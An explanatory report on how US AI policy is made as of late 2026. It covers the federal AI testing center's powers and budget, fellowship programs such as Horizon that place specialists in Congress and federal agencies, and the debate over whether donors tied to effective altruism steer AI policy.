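# Advocacy groups, AI policy and the staffing of AI regulators in the United States

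## How people and ideas reach US AI policy

US government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) draws on people and proposals from outside government. Since about 2021, foundations and nonprofits concerned with the risks of AI have funded, trained or recommended some of the people who work on AI policy in Congress and the federal agencies. Civil-rights, labor and consumer organizations, as well as companies that build AI systems, have supplied testimony, research and proposals. People disagree about whether this outside involvement makes up for a shortage of expertise in government or lets private interests shape the rules.

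### Who makes AI policy

The United States has no general AI regulator. No federal agency licenses AI systems, orders companies to test them before release, or fines companies for releasing unsafe ones. Congress has passed no law broadly regulating the development or use of AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (October 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards, whereas AI companies largely regulate themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

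Several institutions each hold some of the power a regulator would have. Congress can pass binding laws, override state laws (preemption), and decide what agencies may spend. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order alone cannot impose general rules on private companies, so the White House also bargains with them. In late September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump that provides for internal and external reviews of their work.

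Established agencies apply existing laws to AI. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes deceptive claims about an AI product, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI. Some states, including California, have also passed AI laws, and these state laws include requirements to disclose the use of AI.

The Commerce Department can impose export controls with immediate effect. Unlike voluntary programs, these controls are mandatory for companies. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that in June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the AI company Anthropic.

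Since October 4, 2026, the White House has also had a coordinating body called the Super Intelligence Force, named with the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. The White House has released no official account of the Force's powers. What is publicly known about them comes mostly from a copy of the charter, which The Wall Street Journal and Politico reported on and UA.News summarized in *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Under the charter, the Force will prepare recommendations on legislation and may consider legally requiring AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government. It will also study the consequences of overregulation.

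According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff on AI risks, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. Outsiders have two openings. Trump has said that the Force will deal with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The charter also lists the investor David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. But the Force can only coordinate and recommend, so binding a company would still require an act of Congress or an agency with existing authority.

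### The federal AI testing center

The office that comes closest to an AI regulator is the federal AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate. In November 2023, President Joe Biden directed the department to create the center to support his executive order on AI. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute.

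In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order kept the existing federal definition of AI, Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one. A bill before the House would write the office into law under a fourth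 name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The center's work has changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its present duties. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of what their systems can do, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It examines foreign AI systems for security flaws and hidden malicious behavior. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Some of the center's strongest nonprofit supporters would not have chosen that aim.

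Five large developers work with the center: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from spring 2026. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release, and they build on earlier partnerships that the center had renegotiated to fit directives from the commerce secretary.

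Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on the center's findings, however alarming, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, names Coefficient Giving, a foundation that finances much work on AI risk, as its primary funder, and the article argues for a stronger center. Its main example is the export restrictions of June 2026. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and the center's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the restrictions nonetheless resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the tests had little influence. This is one outlet's reconstruction of private discussions, but it fits the center's legal position.

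The center also depends on the administration for permission to publish. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and in November the Associated Press described the halt as continuing. The center still issues draft guidance. It has had no permanent director since the summer, after two short tenures, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

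### How much money the center has

Published figures for the center's budget range from $10 million to $100 million. Most are correct, but they measure different things, and several are proposals.

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At least $55 million | All of NIST's AI research and measurement, fiscal 2026 | Enacted |
| Up to $10 million | The center's share of that sum | Enacted |
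| About $15 million | The $10 million plus half of a separate $10 million award | Transformer's figure for 2026 |
| Up to $15 million | The center, fiscal 2027 | House committee proposal |
| $20 million a year | The center, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Bill approved in committee |
| $100 million a year | The center | Amendment offered and withdrawn |

The first two amounts come from the agreement behind the 2026 spending law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The agreement sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST and a maximum of $10 million for the center. The center also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

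The separate award came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress set up in 2017 for technology projects in civilian agencies. MeriTalk reported the $10 million award when the fund announced it in July 2024. Transformer describes it as a loan split across two years and counts $5 million of it toward 2026, which brings its total to $15 million. The other $15 million in the table is an unrelated amount that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed for fiscal 2027, part of which would go to a grant program on the security of AI chips.

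The figures of $20 million and $100 million a year are authorizations, which set how much Congress may provide, but the money arrives only if Congress later appropriates it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

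Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Associated Press puts that at about eight times the American budget, and Transformer at almost six times. The ratios differ because the Associated Press uses an American budget of $10 million and Transformer uses $15 million, but both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff, and in October 2026 its government promised it a further £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

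The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their mid-2026 models credit it with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none, according to Transformer. Money, staff and the British institute's closer ties to the rest of its government may explain part of the difference.

### Routes for people

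A small office that tests the most advanced AI systems needs rare specialists, and it can bring them in through several legal routes, all decades older than the present interest in AI. The routes differ in who pays the specialist and who directs the work, and the same organization does not always do both.

In ordinary hiring, the agency selects the person, pays the salary from its own budget and supervises the work. The difficulty is pay, since federal law caps most career salaries at around $200,000. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and said this would take resources.

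The center's early leadership shows where such people come from. The Biden administration named five new leaders in the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Two came from other government posts and two from universities. The fifth, Paul Christiano, had run a team at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. Rob Reich, one of the academics, took leave from Stanford to lead the center's contacts with civil society. So both the people who worry most about future AI and the people who study its effects on society had someone at the center, though the appointments alone don't show which of them changed a decision.

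The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state and local governments and eligible nonprofits lend employees to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. A federal supervisor directs the work, and the employee normally returns to the home employer at the end. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays, and either may cover the full cost. A nonprofit can therefore keep a researcher on its payroll while the researcher works inside an agency. Companies, including AI companies, cannot lend staff under this law.

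One such route is to serve as a special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 for people whose advice the government wants for a limited time. These employees may work up to 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay, and may keep an outside job. The agency supervises them, but conflict-of-interest laws apply to them less strictly than to regular employees. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was a special government employee while serving as Trump's AI and crypto czar.

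Congress makes more use of fellowships. An outside organization recruits, trains and pays specialists, and a congressional office or committee takes one on and directs the daily work, often for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such a program since 1973. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service run newer ones that cover AI. In this report, a placed fellow is someone who works in a government office or think tank for a fixed term while an outside organization pays or arranges the salary. Both defenders and critics of outside influence focus on placed fellows because they take direction from the office but depend on a nonprofit for their income.

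Members of advisory bodies keep their regular jobs, meet occasionally and give advice that the government may ignore. A 1972 law requires most federal advisory committees to have a balanced membership and hold open meetings. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks now co-chairs, is preparing a report on AI risks at Trump's request. NIST has a more technical consortium, with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI.

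### Routes for ideas

A proposal can reach policymakers without its author joining the government, most visibly through congressional testimony. A committee's majority party invites most of the witnesses and the minority invites a few. Each witness submits a written statement and answers questions, which members often use to get a position on record. When Obernolte asked Kratsios whether the testing center had enough money, the answer gave Obernolte a Trump official's support for a larger budget.

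Anyone can submit written comments. The center is accepting them until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", roughly how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. When an agency is writing a binding rule, it must respond to significant comments or risk losing in court. The center does not have to respond, because its guidance is voluntary.

Advocates and companies also often send congressional staff suggested wording for bills, though professional drafters in Congress write most bills in their final form. Sponsors sometimes circulate a discussion draft to gather objections before they introduce a bill. Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* this way in June. The draft would give the center a larger role and preempt many state AI laws. Most Democrats found the preemption too broad, according to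 Transformer, and the sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

Think-tank reports work more slowly, by giving staff a detailed proposal to use when a committee wants one. Washington think tanks had spent several years promoting AI chips that can verify their own location, as a way to catch smuggling, before the House Appropriations Committee included a grant program for "secure location verification" in its plans for 2027. This timing suggests that the reports led to the program, but confirming it would require more evidence, such as an account from the staff who wrote the provision.

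It is also hard to credit any single group with the increase that House appropriators proposed for the testing center in 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In April, ARI (2026) and 25 other signatories sent a joint letter asking the appropriators to raise the budgets of NIST and the testing center. The signatories included safety advocates such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the consumer group Public Knowledge, a software trade association, two universities and the company Workday. Within weeks, the committee proposed up to $15 million for the center, 50% more than before, but it also proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by $547 million. OpenAI and Obernolte also asked for more support for the center that year.

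### Groups and funders

The organizations that use these routes fall into a few types. The table lists typical members and funders of each type, but not every organization takes money from every funder in its row.

| Family | Examples | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-oriented groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation, The AI Policy Network | Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute, individual donors from the technology industry |
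| Civil-society groups | Public Knowledge, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO | Members and union dues, foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, some company gifts |
| Think tanks and fellowship programs | Institute for Progress, Foundation for American Innovation, Horizon, TechCongress | Foundations, including Coefficient Giving for several of them, and individual donors |
| AI companies and trade associations | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Software & Information Industry Association | Company revenue, investors and membership fees |

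Safety-oriented groups focus mainly on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Civil-society groups, as the term is used here, are civil-rights, labor, consumer and privacy organizations that focus mainly on harm from AI already in use. Coefficient Giving, which appears in two rows and comes up throughout the debate, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Many of the funders and staff of safety-oriented groups come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

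The think tanks are the hardest to place because they differ in politics as well as funding. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, renamed its AI program "Super Intelligence Policy" in November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond attributed the change to the speed of technical progress and said that preparing policymakers was part of the program's job. The new name matches the term that the president had ordered agencies to use five weeks earlier.

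### Four views of outside influence

Supporters of the fellowships and the outside research argue that government cannot find or afford enough people who understand advanced AI, and that without private money, officials would depend on the companies. Critics of the funders say a small network of wealthy donors, many tied to effective altruism, steers policy toward its own fears by paying for the staff, the studies and the advocates. Many civil-rights, labor and consumer advocates object that talk of future catastrophe takes attention and money away from people whom AI already harms through biased decisions, surveillance or lost work. Others think all of these nonprofits matter far less than the AI companies, which have more money and lobbyists, easier access to the president, and control of the information that any regulator would need.

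## The case for supplying government with AI expertise

People who place specialists in government offices argue that the government is short of AI expertise. Congress and the agencies have taken on AI work faster than they have hired staff who understand the technology, and many of the people who do understand it work for the companies that new rules would regulate.

### The shortage

In October 2026, apparently no House member directly employed anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit the first, for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran said that in other offices, AI goes to a staffer who also handles several other subjects. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation sees the result when congressional staff come to him because their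 boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction (Transformer, *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*).

Kevin Kosar, a scholar of Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told the same outlet that this is a very old problem in a new form. Voters rightly send amateurs to Congress, because representatives should come from different backgrounds. In a parliamentary system, civil servants do more of the policy development, but American legislators have to write the laws themselves, so they rely more on whatever staff they have.

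The executive branch employs more specialists but spreads them unevenly. In June 2026 the White House gave several agencies new duties on AI security. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, reports that some of those agencies have at most a handful of full-time employees working on AI, so one more expert can noticeably extend what an office can do. Horizon, the nonprofit that runs the best-known AI fellowship, published the survey to recruit for a new program, so it had reason to stress the need. But officials with nothing to gain from Horizon have said much the same. Kratsios told Congress that the federal AI testing center's experts could earn far more elsewhere, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

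A shortage of expertise would justify any kind of training or hiring, but the case for nonprofit money in particular depends on who would otherwise fill the gap. Transformer, which shares a major funder with Horizon, reports that companies fill it with briefings whose messages align with their interests. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but also sells the chips that export rules restrict. Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that society cannot rely exclusively on companies to govern technologies with such wide effects. He said the government, which answers to the public, lacks the talent and independent expertise to do its part.

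Supporters add that expertise does not favor one policy. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argues that officials who understand AI are less likely to regulate it either too much or too little.

The argument that government needs AI knowledge is strong, but the claim that the expertise supplied is "independent" is weaker. Coefficient Giving, Horizon's first funder, committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and some Horizon fellows came straight from jobs at large AI companies. Zwetsloot replies that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there. That may well be true, but a donor with no product to sell can also have firm views on what the rules should be.

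Fellowships cannot fix every staffing gap either. By mid-2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks, had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director. No outside program replaces losses on that scale. The government also has its own recruitment program, Tech Force, which began in 2025 and was seeking about 1,000 technologists for limited terms, many times the number that any AI fellowship places.

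### From a career talk to a fellowship

The idea of sending people into junior government posts to gain influence goes back at least to a talk that Jason Matheny (2017) gave to effective altruists. At the time, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He said he had gone into government because other people were better researchers than he was, and a government budget let him fund them.

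Matheny told his listeners that even fairly junior officials influence very large decisions, such as those in the White House budget office and on the staff of the congressional committees that approve spending. He calculated expected value by multiplying the size of a result by its probability, so someone with a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision affects $1 billion in expectation. He also described a biologist at IARPA, a program manager on a limited term, who had more than $50 million to spend on ways of screening synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences.

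The calculation estimates how much money a junior official might influence, not how much good the official would do. If the official's influence made the money 1% more useful, the expected gain would be $10 million, still a large return on one salary. But Matheny chose the 10% as an illustration and gave no evidence that junior staff have such odds. An official with bad judgment would also cause a loss rather than a gain.

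He advised people to consider spending two or five years in government, which he said had nowhere near enough effective altruists. He referred them for practical help to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in the movement. Its *AI policy in the US government* now applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that even a junior role can matter because decision makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff.

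Matheny's early case for government work was openly about putting people who shared certain priorities in posts where they could influence decisions. Zwetsloot, by contrast, presents Horizon as supplying knowledge and leaving the priorities to the host office.

The two men's careers connect the talk to the fellowship. Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, with Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, as its main funder. Zwetsloot helped launch the center and led its research on the AI workforce. While recruiting for it in 2019, he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Employers saw them as risky hires and preferred to teach policy people the basics of AI. Zwetsloot looked for programs that could train the technical candidates in policy, but found very few.

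In 2021 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, opened its own technology policy fellowship and chose the fellows itself. In the call for applicants, it described the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society as one of its top priorities and said that it wanted to help people interested in its priority areas try out policy work. Applicants needed an interest in those long-term effects, or relevant experience or expertise, and had to submit a statement of motivation. Renewals required agreement among the foundation, the fellow and the host.

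Open Philanthropy (2022) put $2,869,940 into the 2022 cohort of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the costs of running the program. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. The hosts were more varied than one might expect from the foundation's priorities. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and the Department of Health and Human Services, where a fellow helped run the program that gave out free Covid tests and masks.

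Zwetsloot had no nonprofit of his own, so he ran this first round inside the foundation, though he says he ran it independently. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, formed in 2022, then took over the fellowship.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

Almost all of Horizon's starting money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of the group's tax filings, gives its 2022 income as $11,937,990. That exactly matches the total of two entries in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list drawn from funders' filings. The entries are for $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy that is sometimes described as Horizon's starting money went to the fellows of the earlier program and their hosts.

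The later money is harder to trace. Good Ventures gave about 39% of the $30.1 million in grants to Horizon that Grantable lists for 2022 to 2024. Almost three-fifths came through organizations that manage donor-advised funds. Individuals recommend gifts from these funds, but the managing organization appears as the giver, so an outsider cannot tell whether Horizon now depends less on a single circle of donors. Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024 and ended that year with almost $20 million in net assets, so no donor could close the program quickly by withholding the next grant.

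Horizon described each step of the application in its call for the 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University republished in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. The program has three levels. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of work experience and no doctorate, and may work only at think tanks. Fellows have a doctorate or at least three years of relevant experience. Senior fellows, a new level for 2027, typically have 12 years or more.

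The selectors say they value attitude, abilities and knowledge above formal credentials. Candidates can show expertise through jobs, research, coursework or "deep self-study", and the program has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. This openness suits policy jobs, which require clear memos as much as technical skill. But it makes the shortage argument a weaker justification for the program, because that argument's most persuasive examples are engineers and scientists whom the government loses to companies that pay more.

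From January to March the chosen fellows train part-time and online so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practice writing memos, and finish with a weekend in Washington to meet people who work in technology policy. Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers and choose among them.

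Horizon starts paying fellows when their placements begin, usually in the summer. The first term is six months for junior fellows and twelve for the others, with a possible second term. Base pay for 2027 is $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, depending on level, plus $17,000 toward benefits. Regular fellows earned $105,000 in 2023 and $113,000 in the 2026 cohort, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*.

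Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon kept pay well below company levels because high salaries would attract people who would not stay on for a government wage. Horizon has since made an exception for urgent work. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, described in July in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), sends experienced people into executive offices as fast as possible. It pays regular fellows $170,000 to $200,000 or more and senior fellows at least $250,000. Since federal law caps most career salaries at around $200,000, many of the senior fellows would have to take a pay cut to stay. Horizon accepts that because it wants people for this program who can contribute from the first day, whereas its main fellowship is meant to start careers.

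Horizon says that fellows take direction only from their hosts once they start work. The predecessor program told applicants that congressional fellows would draft legislation, prepare hearings and build coalitions, and that fellows in agencies would edit policy documents and brief senior officials. Horizon's call for 2027 doesn't restrict the subjects fellows may work on, which can include bills that might interest its donors, but fellows must still follow the host office's rules. In a separate program of small career grants, the Horizon Institute for Public Service does not fund work at 501(c)(4) organizations, which are nonprofits that may lobby without the limits on ordinary charities. That restriction does not apply to the fellows.

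Most alumni stay in the field. In its 2025 call, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that 100% had gone on to policy and public-service jobs or to graduate school. A year later it said that over 90% had moved into full-time roles in policy and government. The figure may have dropped only because Horizon stopped counting graduate students. Both figures include people at think tanks and other policy organizations, so neither shows what share became government employees.

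### Where fellows work

The program has more than doubled in size. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing to place another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January. In the advertisement, Horizon also names staff capacity as the main limit on further growth, which suggests that neither money nor willing hosts are scarce.

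By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to a critical Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That makes it hard to describe the fellowship as partisan. If the count is complete, fewer than one in five placements were in Congress. The rest went to agencies, including the Defense and Commerce Departments, to the White House, and to think tanks as different as the Heritage Foundation and the Brookings Institution. Two-thirds of the 2022 cohort worked outside government. Horizon's website describes past fellows' placements, so outsiders can make the same count for later cohorts.

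TechCongress, an older program, places technologists only in Congress. Travis Moore founded it after six years as a House Democrat's staffer, when he kept getting technology questions and had trouble finding experts. He modeled it on a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. By early 2026 TechCongress had placed 140 people, and about two-thirds of its graduates had moved into public service or nonprofits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows, of whom eight are with Democrats, six are with Republicans and one is at the House Appropriations Committee with no party stated. They work on export controls and data centers but also on privacy, consumer protection and AI's effect on jobs, so the program serves many of the concerns of civil-society groups. A former fellow, Victoria Houed,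 told Roll Call that she had hoped to work on consumer protection but landed in the Speaker's office. She learned there that a member's committee, seniority and place in the leadership count for more than good ideas, which is a reason to temper Matheny's hopes for junior posts.

### Horizon's safeguards

Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, teaches none to its fellows and does not screen them for ideology. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon's policy is to turn away donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Outsiders can verify some of these claims.

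| Safeguard | What outsiders can check | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| No policy positions | Horizon's publications, and a 2022 tax filing that reports no lobbying | Conversations with fellows |
| No donors who seek policy outcomes | Grants that foundations disclose in their own filings | Gifts that Horizon refused, and donors behind donor-advised funds |
| Hosts direct the work | Names of fellows and hosts | Who wrote or argued for a given provision |
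| No ideological screening | Published criteria, and what fellows write under their own names | Rejected applications and the reasons for rejection |
| A conflict-of-interest policy for selecting applicants | The policy, on request | How selectors apply it in a particular case |

The report of no lobbying is easy to confirm but proves little, because tax law treats lobbying as an attempt to influence specific legislation. An organization that pays a Senate aide without instructing the aide on any bill can truthfully report no lobbying.

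Horizon's fundraising rule protects fellows from instructions, but it cannot show that donors are indifferent to who becomes a fellow. Coefficient Giving had an interest in the fellowship without needing to ask for a particular vote, because it wanted people who cared about the long-term effects of AI to gain experience in government. A donor with that aim could honestly satisfy the rule.

Horizon's filing for 2022 lists three voting board members, one of them independent. The other two were the executives who ran the organization. That is common in a new nonprofit, but it left only one outsider on the board to enforce the policies in the first year.

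### What the evaluations measure

Founders Pledge evaluated the Horizon fellowship for donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, interviewing several current and former fellows and several other people in US policy. It found that every fellow had secured a placement and that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. All the fellows it interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. On this basis, Founders Pledge called the program one of the best bets for supporting emerging talent in the field, but said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

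Horizon's placement record is impressive and has lasted. It is less clear how much of that record is due to the program, because Horizon selects people who already want such careers. Zwetsloot has said that it must choose candidates who are willing to live on public-sector pay in the long run. Some of them would have reached Washington anyway, perhaps a year later or in a lesser job. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed selection would give a better estimate of the fellowship's effect, but Founders Pledge does not provide one.

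Staying in public service also doesn't show that a fellow benefited the public, since an alumna can spend ten years at the State Department without improving any decisions, and a fellow who leaves after twelve months may have fixed a serious flaw in a bill. Founders Pledge does not report whether any law, rule or budget changed because of a fellow. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask the hosts what they would have done without the fellow and compare their answers with drafts and memos. Researchers have begun to study how staff affect what legislators do, but not as part of these fellowships' own evaluations.

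Horizon's job advertisement describes the core goal of its programs as maximizing the number of career transitions into technology policy, which is also what its evaluators measured. Zwetsloot has said he expects many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", and to come from having enough people around who can answer a policymaker's question well. These are reasonable aims for a training program. But the evaluations did not measure changes in AI policy, so they can't show whether a donor who gives in order to change it has succeeded, as a critic might fear.

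The evidence of demand is stronger. In its 2021 call, Coefficient Giving noted that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for every fellow it selected in 2020, and that about 100 congressional offices had competed for 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science the year before. But the offices would have got these fellows free of charge, so the figures reflect the appeal of extra staff as well as a need for expertise.

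### Are the fellows lobbyists?

Since Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon was paying the salaries of fellows in key Senate offices, critics have likened the program to lobbying from the inside. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that the host drives their work entirely. A lobbyist tries to move a legislator toward a client's position, while a fellow has to persuade an office to accept free help and then does what the office assigns. The elected member or agency head decides what to do with the result.

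This description of who gives the orders holds up, since nobody has produced an instruction from Horizon or a donor to a fellow about a bill. The Examiner's most suggestive case is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favor tight controls on chips for China, but so do national-security conservatives, and Banks could have held that view before any fellow arrived. His office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, so the case shows only that a fellow was in the office at the relevant time.

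The answer is weaker on selection, because a host chooses only from candidates whom Horizon has already admitted, trained and introduced. If the selectors favored people who worry about catastrophic risk, or if more such people applied because 80,000 Hours and similar groups had encouraged them, an office could choose freely and still end up with an adviser from one school of thought. The predecessor program listed an interest in long-term effects among its selection criteria. Horizon's current criteria are broader, and a person close to the institute told the Examiner anonymously that the fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. These essays and the anonymous account are some evidence of varied views, but they cannot establish the balance of views among more than 80 people.

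Fellows also have a good deal of say in where they work. Most receive several offers, so a fellow who cares about chip exports can pick the committee that writes the export rules. The office directs the work from then on, but the fellow has helped decide which office gets the help.

An office that takes fellows from several programs depends less on any one program's choice of candidates. Congressional offices can also take fellows from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and even some whose pay comes from technology companies, or they can send their own staff to training that the Foundation for American Innovation runs for conservatives. Zwetsloot himself does not regard fellowships as a long-term solution. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they are too small to meet the need and that government should have permanent in-house expertise. An office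 that hired its own AI specialist would choose from everyone who applied, but it would have to fund the salary.

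## The charge that a donor network steers AI policy

Critics of Coefficient Giving point out that the foundation may have paid for both a fellow placed in a Senate office and the think-tank report the office uses to check the fellow's advice. The office may believe it has two independent opinions.

### One donor behind several experts

By 2023, Coefficient Giving had funded four organizations that could all inform a senator's view on whether companies should need a license to build the most advanced AI systems. A Horizon fellow could brief the senator using reports from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and suggest a witness from RAND, a research organization that has advised the US military since the 1940s. The senator might also have read the statement on the "risk of extinction from AI" that the Center for AI Safety organized that May. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI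 advisers took over Washington* brought the charge to wide attention in October 2023 and is the source of the figures below.

| Recipient | Role in the debate | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon's first fellows | Staff in government offices and think tanks | Almost $3 million, 2022 |
| CSET | Reports and testimony | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | Reports, testimony and advice to the White House | $5.5 million and $10 million, 2023 |
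| Center for AI Safety | Public statements and advocacy | $5.2 million, late 2022 |

A donor network's influence can be a problem even if the experts it funds are sincere and take no orders. A foundation that worries about catastrophe can fund people who already share that worry, which puts more of them in Washington than there would otherwise be and gives them more time to write. If four experts agree because one donor picked all four, the senator learns little more from their agreement than from one expert's opinion. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended a Senate forum on AI that autumn, described the network to Politico as well organized and "so homogenous in their ideology".

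Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation, answered that it funds many people who do not share its concern about catastrophic risks. CSET's spokesperson said that the center chooses its own research projects and that some of its researchers emphasize harms from AI already in use. The variety of Horizon's hosts also supports Levine's answer. But CSET got almost all its money from one foundation, and a think tank in that position knows what its donor cares about without instructions. Neither the critics nor the foundation offered a count of Washington's AI specialists by funder and opinion, which would show how uniform the specialists are.

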